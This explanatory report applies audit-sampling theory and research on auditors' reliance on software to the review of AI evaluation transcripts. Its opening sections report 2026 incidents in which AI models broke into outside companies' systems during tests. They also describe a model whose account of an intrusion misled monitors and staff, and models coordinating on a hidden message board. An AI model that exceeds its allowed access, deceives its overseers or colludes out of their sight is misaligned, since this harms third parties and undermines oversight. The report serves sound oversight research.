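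Automated monitors can be misled in the same way as people. One of the offline monitors that Anthropic tested, which read transcripts after the fact, would have missed one of the incidents because it accepted the model's account. Anthropic's staff did recognize the intrusion, but in July they too accepted the model's explanation of why it had happened.

The comparison with managers is limited because a manager who hides a fraud knows about it, whereas Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Some of the tools researchers used to examine the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The September account also depends on automated graders. Staff read outputs the graders had flagged but couldn't check every verdict, so the investigation shared some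 of the weakness of the reviews it examined. Anthropic has the most confidence in its comparisons between conditions, such as the reruns with and without added evidence, because an error in the grader is likely to affect both conditions.

### How frauds and intrusions come to light

In the 2026 report on occupational fraud by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, 43% of cases came to light through a tip, typically from an employee, customer or supplier. External audits and automated monitoring find far fewer frauds. Each accounted for about one case in twenty or fewer in recent earlier editions of the report.

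These figures count only detected frauds, so they don't show what share of all frauds a tip or an audit would catch. If an employee reports a theft in March, the auditors who arrive in December can't be the first to find it. External auditors also look for material misstatements, and many thefts are too small to count as material. The low share for audits means that companies learn of many frauds from people who weren't carrying out a formal check, not that auditors miss 95% of the frauds present during an audit.

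The AI intrusions of 2026 followed a similar pattern:

| Case | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By July | The target, Hugging Face, caught it |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Staff assembled transcripts for METR in August |
| Google | May | Irregular says the developers heard in late July |

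WUWM (2026) reported that in OpenAI's case, the target caught the models before they could take the test answers they were looking for. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers also found in their own review that the models had been using an internal message board to help each other before the breach, without the company's knowledge.

Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a similar exercise in an environment run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had published the story (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular told Sabin that the relevant developers had been notified in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents on July 27, which may have led to that notice. If so, Google learned about intrusions that had happened in May because Hugging Face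 had caught a different company's models. Sabin also reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. Anthropic said much the same about its research model in July, before the reruns showed how often that model would have continued.

Meta's case is less clear. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a configuration error like Anthropic's, and Irregular ran that test too. Meta confirmed the intrusion in early August, after a press report. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company was still investigating at the time and planned to publish more once it had established the facts. Irregular's notice may have alerted Meta as well, but this isn't clear from the public accounts.

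Automated tests have fewer sources of tips than companies do. A dishonest bookkeeper has coworkers who may notice something odd, while a model can work overnight in a sandbox with no one watching. The victims may not notice either. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organizations affected by the first incidents, and neither had detected the activity. In the Mythos 5 case, a public software registry removed the model's harmful upload in less than an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to what was happening in their test.

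Dividing the work between the companies made it easier for each to overlook the problem. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so their expectations about how the tests would run could differ. An audit firm that relies on another firm's work in a foreign subsidiary has to settle who will check what. In these tests, each company could assume that the other had confirmed the machines were offline.

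Anthropic has since tried to rely less on people reviewing transcripts afterward. A new classifier monitors for models that probe the edges of a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the network setup before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. In Anthropic's own tests, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents, though Anthropic knew about that behavior when it built them.

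Alerts also help only if reviewers take them seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

METR's investigation could provide an outside check. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with its investigators, which allows for the kind of tip that exposes fraud. The initial agreement, announced on September 9, lasted eight weeks with an option to extend. As of November 23, METR's list of publications contained no report on the incidents, although the list is not always complete. The public evidence on how well the three searches worked therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic, which carried them out.

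## Does checking every transcript remove the need for sampling?

People still need to sample transcripts when software reads all of them. This full coverage removes the risk that unread transcripts differ from the read ones, but the software can still misjudge what it reads. People can find its misses only by reading transcripts it passed, and there are usually too many of those to read in full.

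An example with invented numbers shows how much reading this takes. A developer has 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a real failure. An automated grader reads them all, catches 80% of the failures, and flags 1% of the acceptable transcripts.

| | Real failure | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Passed | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

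Only 7.4% of the flags are correct, mainly because failures are so rare. The 20 missed failures are much harder to find, since only about one in every 4,900 passed transcripts contains one.

### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

*Sampling risk* is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than the same test would give on the whole population. Suppose the developer had run the grader on only 10,000 transcripts, chosen at random. They would contain ten real failures on average, but by chance they might contain five or fifteen, which would make the developer's estimate of the failure rate too low or too high.

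*Non-sampling risk* is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling risk. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, gives the examples of an auditor using unsuitable procedures, misreading the evidence, or failing to recognize an error in it. The grader's 20 misses are errors of this kind.

In *full-population testing*, as auditors call it, software tests every item in a set. This removes sampling risk but doesn't change non-sampling risk. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the US, acknowledges in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. For example, asking every customer to confirm a recorded debt won't reveal debts that the company never recorded.

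Grading more transcripts doesn't prevent misses either. If the developer doubled the number of transcripts to 200,000 with the same grader, it would get a more precise estimate of how often the grader flags something, but the number of misses would also double, to about 40.

### What testing everything gains

Full-population testing is still a large improvement on sampling alone. People who read 1,079 transcripts at random would come across about one real failure, compared with 80 if they read the 1,079 that the grader flagged.

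Auditors have a similar reason to want to check every item, since a small sample is unlikely to include a rare but serious error. Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling?* (2025) describes software that checks whether every invoice, rather than perhaps 100, has the correct sales tax, complies with approval limits and uses consistent ledger codes. *Using Data Analytics to Test Audit Engagements* (Uddin and Christakos, 2022) gives the example of a tool that matches each recorded sale to a later payment from the customer.

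*Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling* (Huang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a set of purchase transactions. Full-population testing identified "problematic transactions" more effectively and more efficiently.

That term is broader than "misstatement". A purchase that lacks a required approval is a problem even if the company recorded the right amount, and as the PCAOB points out, someone may have authorized it properly without leaving a record. How a study defines a problem also determines what the comparison can show. If a problem is any transaction that breaks one of the software's rules, software that applies those rules to every transaction will find all of them by definition, while a sample will find only some. This comparison measures how much sampling risk the software removes. To measure non-sampling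 risk as well, researchers need a list of problems compiled without using the software's rules, such as frauds that investigators later confirmed.

*Full Population Testing*, a paper on checking changes to companies' ledgers, presents a method that identifies the exact portion of a ledger that is "error-free with respect to the auditors' tests". That qualification is important because a tool that matches sales to payments will pass a sale that the company booked in December but should have booked in January, as long as the customer paid. Likewise, the 98,921 passed transcripts are free of failures only with respect to the grader's instructions.

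Auditors also use software to predict what a total should be and compare it with the recorded figure. *Can Substantive Analytical Procedures with Data and Data Analytics Replace Sampling*, a commentary on earlier studies, finds that these predictions generally don't give a high level of assurance about revenue, even with advanced models. It concludes that prediction and sampling often complement each other because their risks differ.

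### A larger sample from a faulty process

When auditors learn that a process is unreliable, they often test more of its output. This works if the process makes scattered errors that the test can recognize, but not if it leaves something out. Mauldin and Wolfe (2013), in *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*, tested whether auditors can distinguish between these two kinds of problem.

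Senior auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, with three and a half years' experience on average, received a written case about a company that builds production systems under contracts that take a year or more. The company books revenue according to how much of each job it has finished, which it calculates by dividing its costs so far by its expected total costs. Suppose a contract is worth $10 million and the company has spent $4 million. If its engineers expect to spend another $4 million, the company counts the job as half finished and books $5 million. If the engineers have forgotten $2 million of future costs, the job is only 40% finished, and the company has booked $1 million too much.

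In the case, the lead engineer had left abruptly, and an inexperienced replacement consistently left out some future costs. The auditors had planned to review the engineers' cost reports. They were told explicitly that the reports now understated costs and that revenue was therefore too high. A larger sample of the reports would not help, because the missing costs weren't in any of them.

Of the 79 auditors whose answers Mauldin and Wolfe could classify, 26 (33%) wrongly judged that a larger sample would be enough. Four of 14 more experienced managers made the same mistake in a follow-up. The researchers separately interviewed five audit partners, who all recognized that a larger sample wouldn't be enough and were surprised that so many of the senior auditors had not.

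The researchers then gave the senior auditors a two-page tutorial explaining that scattered errors call for a larger sample, while biased evidence calls for a different source. Afterward, 94% of all participants correctly answered a question about what a biased process requires. But this didn't always change their decision about the case. Some auditors had read that the planned tests were already complete and had found nothing wrong. Those results were falsely reassuring because the tests had only compared the faulty reports with figures based on those same reports.

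| Auditors who first chose a larger sample | Changed their answer after the tutorial |
|---|---|
| Had not seen the clean test results | 8 of 14 |
| Had seen the clean test results | 0 of 12 |

The groups are small, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The clean results made no significant difference to the auditors' first answers. If anything, fewer of those who had seen them chose the larger sample. But the effect suggests that a general explanation of bias may not be enough to make people reconsider once they have accepted a clean result from a biased test.

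Recognizing the problem also didn't guarantee a good solution. Some auditors read a version in which only the company's project supervisors knew about the missing costs. They could either check the engineers' estimates against suppliers' documents, which wouldn't contain those costs, or ask customers how far along each project was. Most (24 of 38) preferred the documents. Checking documents is the most familiar kind of audit test, so it probably came to mind first.

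The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible, but Mauldin and Wolfe conclude that this risk may be larger than auditors realize. Their participants worked alone on a paper case, whereas in a real audit a manager or partner might correct the mistake. Their follow-up with managers suggests that some would not.

Evaluators make the same mistake if they respond to a known gap in a grader's rubric by grading more transcripts. The food-ordering agent's rubric had no category for a faulty confirmation step, and grading another thousand conversations would not have added one. A larger sample also can't reveal a failure in records that nobody searched, as with Anthropic's January intrusion. In both cases, evaluators need another source of evidence, such as a person who reads transcripts that the grader passed.

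### How many passed transcripts do people need to read?

Suppose people read *n* of the 98,921 passed transcripts, chosen at random. Each of the 20 misses has a chance of *n*/98,921 of being among them. The chance that people read at least one miss is therefore approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/98,921)²⁰

A team that reads 300 passed transcripts has about a 6% chance of finding at least one missed failure. The team will most likely find nothing wrong, even though the grader missed a fifth of all failures.

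People also miss failures in transcripts they do read. In the study of the ordering agent, one annotator noticed only about 56% of the apparently defective conversations. The third column of the table uses an assumed detection rate of 60%, and the last column uses an assumed review time of five minutes per transcript.

| Passed transcripts read | Chance of reading a miss | Chance of noticing one | Reading time |
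|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 4% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 18% | 11% | 83 hours |
| 5,000 | 65% | 46% | 417 hours |
| 13,800 | 95% | 83% | 1,150 hours |
| 22,900 | 99% | 95% | 1,908 hours |

Reviewers who notice every failure would need to read about 13,800 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. At five minutes per transcript, that would take one person about seven months of full-time work. If they noticed only 60% of failures, they would need to read about 22,900, which would take nearly a year. Long agent transcripts would each take far longer than five minutes.

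A small sample with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen items contain no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 300 transcripts, that limit is 1%. The actual miss rate in the example is about 0.02%, so the limit would be correct but not very informative. A miss rate of 1% would mean nearly 1,000 misses among the passed transcripts. Since the grader correctly flagged 80 failures, its recall could then be as low as 8%. After reading every flagged transcript and 300 passed ones, the team still couldn't tell whether the grader catches four in five failures or fewer than one in ten.

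A random sample of 300 is better suited to finding common problems. If a gap in the rubric affects 1% of the passed transcripts, reviewers who read 300 of those at random have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. A small random sample would have exposed the defects that the ordering agent's gate let through.

### Why auditors can work with smaller samples

Auditors routinely draw conclusions from much smaller samples. The FRC entered the same example into the sample-size calculators of seven large firms. The population was worth £31.5 million, and the auditors could accept errors of up to £1.2 million. The risk was significant, and the auditors had no evidence from other tests. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items.

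The arithmetic is much the same as for transcripts. An error of £1.2 million is 3.8% of the total. If the auditor picks individual pounds at random and examines the invoice each belongs to, each pick has a 3.8% chance of being an erroneous pound, so about 77 picks give a 95% chance of including at least one. The misses in the transcript example are nearly 200 times rarer than these erroneous pounds, so the sample has to be nearly 200 times larger.

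Auditors can accept even more errors when they test whether a company's staff follow its procedures. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors might accept staff failing to follow a procedure 5% of the time if they rely heavily on it, and 10% or more if they rely on it less.

Auditors can accept such rates because they are looking for errors that are large relative to the whole company, and a large error takes up a large share of the money they sample from. Transcripts have no monetary value to show which ones matter most. A transcript in which a model breaks into an outside company counts as one item, just like one in which it flatters a user. For flattery, an evaluator might reasonably accept a miss rate of 1%, and reviewing a few hundred transcripts could be enough. For break-ins, even 0.02% may be too high.

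An evaluator can read fewer transcripts by sampling them in stages. *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees* (Kato and Nakagawa, 2026) develops such a method for audits. The auditor sets a tolerable error rate, then examines one item at a time and recalculates the share of errors after each, stopping when the share crosses one of two limits. If it rises above the upper limit, the auditor concludes that there are too many errors. If it falls below the lower limit, the auditor accepts the population. The limits change as the sample grows, and the auditor calculates them in advance to control the chances of both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the population.

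Both chances matter to evaluators. Suppose the developer tolerates a miss rate of up to 0.1% and accepts the grader only if people find no misses in about 2,950 passed transcripts. This rule has a 95% chance of rejecting a grader whose miss rate is exactly 0.1%. But it would also reject the grader in the example, whose miss rate is only a fifth of the limit, about 45% of the time, because people would read at least one of its 20 misses. To reject good graders less often, the developer would have to allow a few misses and read more transcripts.

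Kato and Nakagawa assume that an auditor who inspects every item knows the exact error rate. This isn't true if the auditor makes mistakes. If people read all 98,921 passed transcripts and noticed 60% of the 20 failures among them, they would find about 12 and might conclude that there were no others. A later section covers how to estimate the rest, for example by planting known failures or comparing what two reviewers found.

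### Choosing where to read

Random samples need to be so large because nearly all of the transcripts in them are acceptable. People can read far fewer transcripts if they can guess where the misses are. Suppose all 20 misses are in a group of about 1,980 passed transcripts, where they are 50 times as common as among passed transcripts overall. If people read 300 transcripts chosen at random from this group, they have a 96% chance of reading at least one miss, compared with 6% if the 300 are chosen from all the passed transcripts. If they notice 60% of the misses they read, they still have an 85% chance of noticing at least one.

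All of this depends on guessing where the misses are. If the group contains only two of the 20 misses, the chance of reading one falls to 28%, and if it contains none, the chance is zero. Reviewers who find no misses in the group can't tell whether the grader works well or the misses are elsewhere. Before the intrusions of 2026 came to light, Anthropic had little chance of guessing right, because it thought its test machines were offline.

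Auditors distinguish sampling from deliberately choosing specific items. At the firms the FRC reviewed, auditors could first test the items that seemed most important or most likely to be fraudulent, then draw a sample from the rest. The audit files rarely explained the choice of items. When they did, the explanation was usually just that the auditors had taken everything above a certain size, such as half the tolerable error, with no reason given for the cutoff.

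Auditors also must not apply results from one part of a population to the rest. Under the FRC's standard, if 20% of the items account for 90% of the value and the auditor samples only those, the conclusion covers only that 90%. Likewise, a clean result from the group of 1,980 transcripts provides no evidence about the other 96,900 or so.

People can allow for a wrong guess by dividing their reading. If they read 200 transcripts from the suspected group and 100 random ones from the rest, they have an 88% chance of reading a miss when the guess is right, but only about a 2% chance when all the misses are elsewhere. The 100 random transcripts are unlikely to catch rare failures, but they can reveal a common problem nobody suspected. If none of them contains a failure, the miss rate outside the suspected group is probably below about 3%.

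The grader's output can help people guess which transcripts to read. If it gives a score instead of just pass or fail, they can start with transcripts that barely passed. They can also look for signs of trouble that didn't affect the verdict, such as the bug notes on the ordering agent's conversations. But these methods only help with failures that the grader partly detected. If the evidence wasn't in the text the grader read, or its instructions treated the behavior as acceptable, a transcript with a missed failure may have a perfect score.

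Finding a single miss can be far more useful than one correction to the failure count, because it can also show people where to look next. When auditors find several errors with something in common, such as a location or a type of transaction, the British standard lets them extend their tests to every item with that feature. The outside partner that caught Fable 5.1 outside its sandbox did much the same when it searched its older records.

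### Combining human ratings with the grader's

Developers often have people rate some transcripts to check a grader, then discard those ratings and report only the grader's results. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping both. The grader first rates every item, then people rate a random selection of them. The evaluator sets each item's chance of selection, which can differ between groups.

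The human ratings then correct the grader's total. If a failure counts as 1 and an acceptable transcript as 0, the estimate is

grader's total + sum of (human rating − grader's rating) ÷ (chance of selection)

The sum covers only transcripts that people rated. Dividing by the chance of selection weights each one to represent similar transcripts that nobody read. Statisticians call this kind of estimator *doubly robust*. Because the evaluator knows the chances of selection, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is poor, as long as the human ratings are correct.

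In the running example, the grader flags 1,079 transcripts. People read all of them and find 999 false alarms, which lowers the estimated number of failures to 80. They also read 300 of the passed transcripts, each of which stands for about 330. The estimate stays at 80 if they find no misses and rises to 410 if they find one. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average 100, the true number of failures, but about 94% of reviews would give 80 and none could give 100.

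The method works better when failures are common or the ratings vary more. Kim calculates how many human ratings an evaluator needs from *R²*, the squared correlation between the human ratings and the grader's. It is 0 if the grader's ratings don't help predict the human ones and 1 if they predict them perfectly. Suppose an evaluator would need 200 human ratings without a grader. If *R²* is 0.7 and the grader rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings give the same precision. Grading more items would reduce that number only slightly, because the evaluator would still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60, human ratings.

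For the grader in the running example, *R²* is about 0.06, because the 999 false alarms greatly weaken the correlation. If people rated a simple random sample of all the transcripts, also using the grader's ratings would save them at most about 6% of the work. A grader can have 80% recall and pass 99% of acceptable transcripts and still do little to reduce the amount of human rating needed.

Kim's design can also assign more human ratings to the kinds of items where the grader predicts them poorly. In one example, the grader rates two groups of 500 items, with an *R²* of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The plan that needs the fewest human ratings has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Kim contrasts this with a plan that needs 195, but that plan puts 150 of them in the group where the grader already does well. By Kim's formula, rating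 the same share of each group would take about 101. Across the cases Kim compares, the best plan needs at most 12.9% fewer ratings than equal shares would.

An evaluator could use the design when a grader's reliability differs by subject. For example, graders tend to do better on violence than on unsafe financial advice, so people could rate a larger share of the financial conversations. The evaluator would first need to estimate *R²* for each subject from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, they will plan too few human ratings. When failures are rare, a pilot may not contain any. A random pilot of 300 transcripts from the running example would include no real failures about 74% of the time.

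The design also treats human ratings as correct, and Kim developed it mainly for tasks with a single exchange. If human raters and the grader both miss a failure in a long transcript, their ratings agree and the formula does not correct the error.

Kim's method estimates how many failures there are, but a developer also needs to find them to fix their causes. Reviewers who never missed a failure and read all 1,079 flagged transcripts and 300 random passed ones would find the 80 failures that the grader flagged, but would have only about a 1 in 17 chance of finding any of the other 20. If they noticed 60% of the failures they read, they would find about 48. More careful reading could raise that number from 48 to 80, but to find many of the remaining 20, the developer would need a better grader or a better idea of which passed transcripts to read.

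## Do auditors defer to their software or distrust it?

Some auditors accept what their software reports without checking it, while others give sound evidence less weight because it came from a machine.

Researchers have mostly studied deference and distrust in different settings, so it is hard to tell whether the findings conflict. Studies of deference tend to follow people, often beginners, who use a tool to do a task, while studies of distrust tend to give experienced auditors a result that contradicts their client.

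### The theory of technology dominance

In the 1980s, large accounting firms promoted expert systems, programs that make a specialist's knowledge available to less experienced staff. A decade later, the firms had almost entirely abandoned them. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the *theory of technology dominance* in 1998 to explain why professionals hadn't relied on these systems and what would happen to those who did.

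*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) defines reliance as taking a system's workings and output into account, to a greater or lesser degree, in one's own decision. Among people with little or moderate experience, the least experienced rely on a system most. More experienced people rely on it when the task is difficult, they know the system well, and it approaches the problem as they think an expert would.

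The theory predicts that relying on an expert system will help experts and harm beginners. An expert can weigh the system's advice against their own knowledge, while a beginner can't tell whether the advice is reasonable and may also have entered the wrong information. It also predicts that, over the years, users will lose their skills or never develop them, and the profession will stop advancing.

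The conditions for reliance have some support. Sutton and colleagues cite two experiments that tested most of them together. The experiments confirmed all but familiarity, which the researchers couldn't assess because every participant claimed to know the system well. Sutton and colleagues also count archival work by Williams as strong support. But in a dissertation on more than 4,900 transactions at one organization, Williams found that people relied less on decision aids with more complex software. Sutton and colleagues suggest that a complex aid is a sign of a complex task. If so, this result contradicts the theory, which predicts that people rely more on aids when tasks are harder.

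The prediction about beginners has held up better. In a 2011 experiment by Seow, beginners looked for weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud. Those whose software took them through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses that weren't on it than those who had to explore for themselves. In a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues, doctors gave up their own diagnosis when a computer system did not suggest it, and in 5.2% of all cases the diagnosis they gave up was correct. More experienced doctors did this less. Arnold and Sutton, with other colleagues, also found that a system for insolvency decisions made beginners more biased and experts less so.

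### Does long use erode skill?

The clearest case of lost skill that Sutton and colleagues describe is a corporate finance department whose staff handed a tax-planning task over to a new system. When the company dropped the system a few years later, the same people could no longer do the task. But this is only one company, and people may forget a task they haven't done for years, whatever the reason they stopped.

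Other studies examine skills that people never acquire. McCall and colleagues (2008) had one group of management accountants learn with a computerized reference system and another with printed materials. The computer group did better at first, but several weeks later, when neither group had any materials, it remembered less and performed worse. Dowling and colleagues (2008) had senior auditors from several firms identify risks by hand. Those whose firms used highly restrictive software, which forces staff through fixed steps, did significantly worse, though the firms may also have differed in hiring and training. Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, offers qualitative evidence that the more auditors depend on decision aids and the longer they have used them, the less they know about their work.

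Audit firms are less worried. Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, interviewed 14 people, nearly all at audit firms and half of them partners. The firms generally kept their AI tools optional and limited them to narrow tasks, although audit managers who didn't use a tool had to explain why. Several interviewees said juniors would lose only skills for repetitive work that would soon be obsolete anyway. One partner saw a dilemma in which AI won't learn to do harder tasks if firms give it the routine work, but auditors won't learn to do those tasks if firms give them to AI.

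Seethamraju and Hecimovic observed no loss of competence, but their interviews were a weak test of this. Senior people at firms that build these tools have reason to be optimistic, and nobody measured what the junior auditors could do without the tools. The juniors' own opinions might not be reliable either. At one large firm, beginners who used restrictive software thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because they could finish tasks easily, while more experienced colleagues doubted that the beginners could manage without it.

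A better test would measure the same auditors' skills before and after their firm introduces a tool. Jarijch's *Impact of Process Mining Tools on Process Analysis* describes a plan for such a test with a large accounting firm. The test will include few auditors, though, and may be too short for long-term effects to appear.

### Discounting the firm's own AI

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors give evidence less weight when it comes from AI. The working paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports results from 170 senior auditors who worked at the four largest accounting firms and had an average of four years' experience.

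The auditors read a case about a bank's estimate of how much to set aside for bad loans. Their own firm's evidence suggested that the bank had set aside $28 million too little, overstating its profits by the same amount. The dispute was about the value of the property securing the loans, because the bank's managers had updated old appraisals using the two most optimistic of three price indices, whereas the audit firm had used all three. The managers were confident in their method and preferred not to change the estimate. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment.

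Half of the auditors read that the firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and half that it came from its AI system. The evidence was otherwise identical, and both groups read that the firm approved of the source. The researchers also varied how the bank's managers had reached their values. In one version, the managers applied market data to every property in the same way, and in the other, they relied on the judgment of loan officers, who used various methods.

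In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (2022), Commerford and Holman ran a similar experiment with 98 audit managers. The client was an insurer that appeared to have set aside $28 million too little for claims, and the researchers varied how fully the specialist or the AI system explained its estimate. The table shows the average adjustment in both experiments.

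| | Evidence from a human | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bank applied market data uniformly | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Bank relied on loan officers' judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Insurer, brief explanation | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Insurer, detailed explanation | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

In the first row, auditors who received AI evidence proposed adjustments 43% smaller than those who received the same evidence from a human. The AI group still moved 40% of the way to their firm's figure, so they discounted the AI's evidence but did not ignore it. When the bank relied on its loan officers' judgment, the difference between the groups was much smaller and not statistically significant. The auditors seem to have doubted the AI mainly when the client's figure looked rigorous, even though managers could have biased that figure in both versions.

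The difference between the first two rows is less certain than the large gap in the first row. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered key facts about the case, and the difference is not statistically significant if they are included. The experiment also dates from a time when few auditors knew such tools, and only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit. If familiarity increases reliance, as the theory of technology dominance predicts, auditors today may discount AI less.

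In the insurance experiment, auditors given a detailed explanation relied more on the AI and less on the human specialist, which closed the gap between the two. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but together they suggest that distrust of AI accounted for only part of the original gap. Perhaps half of it came from excessive trust in a human expert whose reasoning the auditors hadn't seen.

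These experiments also can't show whether detailed explanations help people judge AI evidence correctly. The AI's evidence was reasonable in each experiment, so greater reliance looked like an improvement. Detailed explanations could do harm if they also make people rely more on an AI that is wrong.

*Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) found that auditors also react to how a firm describes its software. In the experiment, 100 auditors were told that, according to their firm's system, an oil and gas company had overvalued a patent by $10.5 million. Half read that the system could learn and adapt, and the other half read that its method was fixed.

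When forecasts of gas prices diverged, making the patent's value harder to estimate, auditors with the adaptive system proposed an average adjustment of $6.6 million, compared with $5.0 million for those with the fixed one. When the forecasts were steadier, auditors with the adaptive system proposed less, $5.7 million compared with $6.7 million. Neither gap is statistically significant on its own, and the evidence that uncertainty changed the system's effect is modest, but Ulla and Commerford found a similar pattern in a second experiment with 145 people with business degrees. In Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025), which summarizes the published version, Ulla advises firms that how they describe an AI system can significantly change how much people rely on it.

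Auditors' confidence in their own skills may also affect whether they accept advice based on AI. Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest skills, and the weakest often included data analytics and IT. They then assessed a client's aggressive estimate with help from a valuation specialist, who gave the same advice in every version but relied on AI to varying degrees. According to Gies College of Business (2026), auditors who feel that their AI skills are inadequate defensively discount good advice that draws on AI. Evidently, they do so even when a human specialist gives the advice.

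Corporate financial managers, whose estimates auditors challenge, may react differently from auditors. In an experiment reported by the Wisconsin School of Business, managers at companies that used AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the auditor's evidence came from AI than when it came from a human. Managers at other companies trusted the two sources almost equally.

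### What supervisors want and what outsiders think

Auditors can use a tool's reputation as an excuse to reach the conclusion their boss prefers. Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, tested this by varying two things unrelated to the evidence: whether the auditors thought their analytics tool was more or less sophisticated than others on the market, and whether the partner in charge had complained that earlier audits were too skeptical or not skeptical enough.

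Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a study in which 84 auditors assessed the value of a client's business unit. The case contained planted errors and inconsistencies, which meant the value was too high. When the partner wanted less skepticism, auditors with the supposedly more sophisticated tool gave more weight to evidence that supported the client, and they expected the partner to think better of them for it. Auditors with the supposedly less sophisticated tool did not show this effect. When the partner wanted more skepticism, the tool's supposed sophistication made no difference.

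Outside reviewers may rate an audit lower because the auditors used software. Four researchers interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020) had experienced audit partners and managers review the results of a hypothetical audit. Half of the reviewers read that the audit team had used data analytics, and half that it had used traditional methods. Both versions provided the same level of assurance, but the reviewers rated the analytics version lower in quality. The researchers attribute this to the *effort heuristic*, the habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something.

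In a second experiment, reviewers first read a speech. When the speech stressed effort, they again rated the analytics audit lower. When it stressed doing the right work well, they rated the two audits about the same, although the speech never mentioned analytics. The reviewers had 24 years' experience on average, so a short text can change even experienced reviewers' ratings, at least for the length of an experiment.

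An outside reviewer of a safety evaluation might make the same mistake by preferring a developer whose staff read 5,000 transcripts to one whose software checked 100,000. The hours staff spent reading are a poor guide to how many failures staff and software caught together.

### Can one explanation cover both habits?

Deference and distrust might have the same motive. Users may accept a clean result because it lets them finish, and look for reasons to doubt a reported problem because it means more work and perhaps an argument with a client. Both habits would then reduce the number of problems that people pursue, so they wouldn't cancel out.

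Several results fit this pattern. The beginners in Seow's study didn't look beyond what their software prompted them to check. The auditors who discounted AI evidence were avoiding a dispute with managers who didn't want an adjustment. The auditors in Koreff and Perreault's study used a tool's reputation only when the partner wanted an easier audit. Auditors also follow up less on red flags from tests they didn't help develop, according to NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025). The next section examines that finding.

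Other results don't fit. The financial managers in the Wisconsin experiment had the most to gain from doubting the AI, since its evidence contradicted their own company's estimate. Yet some of them accepted more evidence from the AI than from a human. In studies of tax software, beginners overreacted to its warnings instead of explaining them away. The doctors in Goddard's study gave up correct diagnoses when the system disagreed with them, although giving in was arguably the quickest way to finish.

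This explanation also fits the outside reviewers poorly. They rated an audit lower because software had saved labor, and their distrust would, if anything, lead them to ask more questions. Perhaps people like a tool that saves them work but are suspicious when it saves work for someone they are judging.

Avoiding conflict can't fully explain Commerford and Holman's results. The client's managers disagreed with the evidence in every version of the case, but auditors discounted the AI more than the human only when the explanation was brief. A motive to avoid conflict might explain why auditors with human evidence also stopped well short of $28 million. But something else must have made the AI evidence easier to dismiss, possibly the lack of a detailed explanation.

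None of these studies tests the idea directly. In the experiments that compare AI with human specialists, the AI always contradicts the client. Researchers would also need to give some auditors a clean result from an AI and others the same result from a human, then count how many in each group keep looking for problems. If auditors discount whatever an AI reports, more of the AI group should keep looking. If they discount only unwelcome results, the AI group should be no more likely to keep looking, and perhaps less likely.

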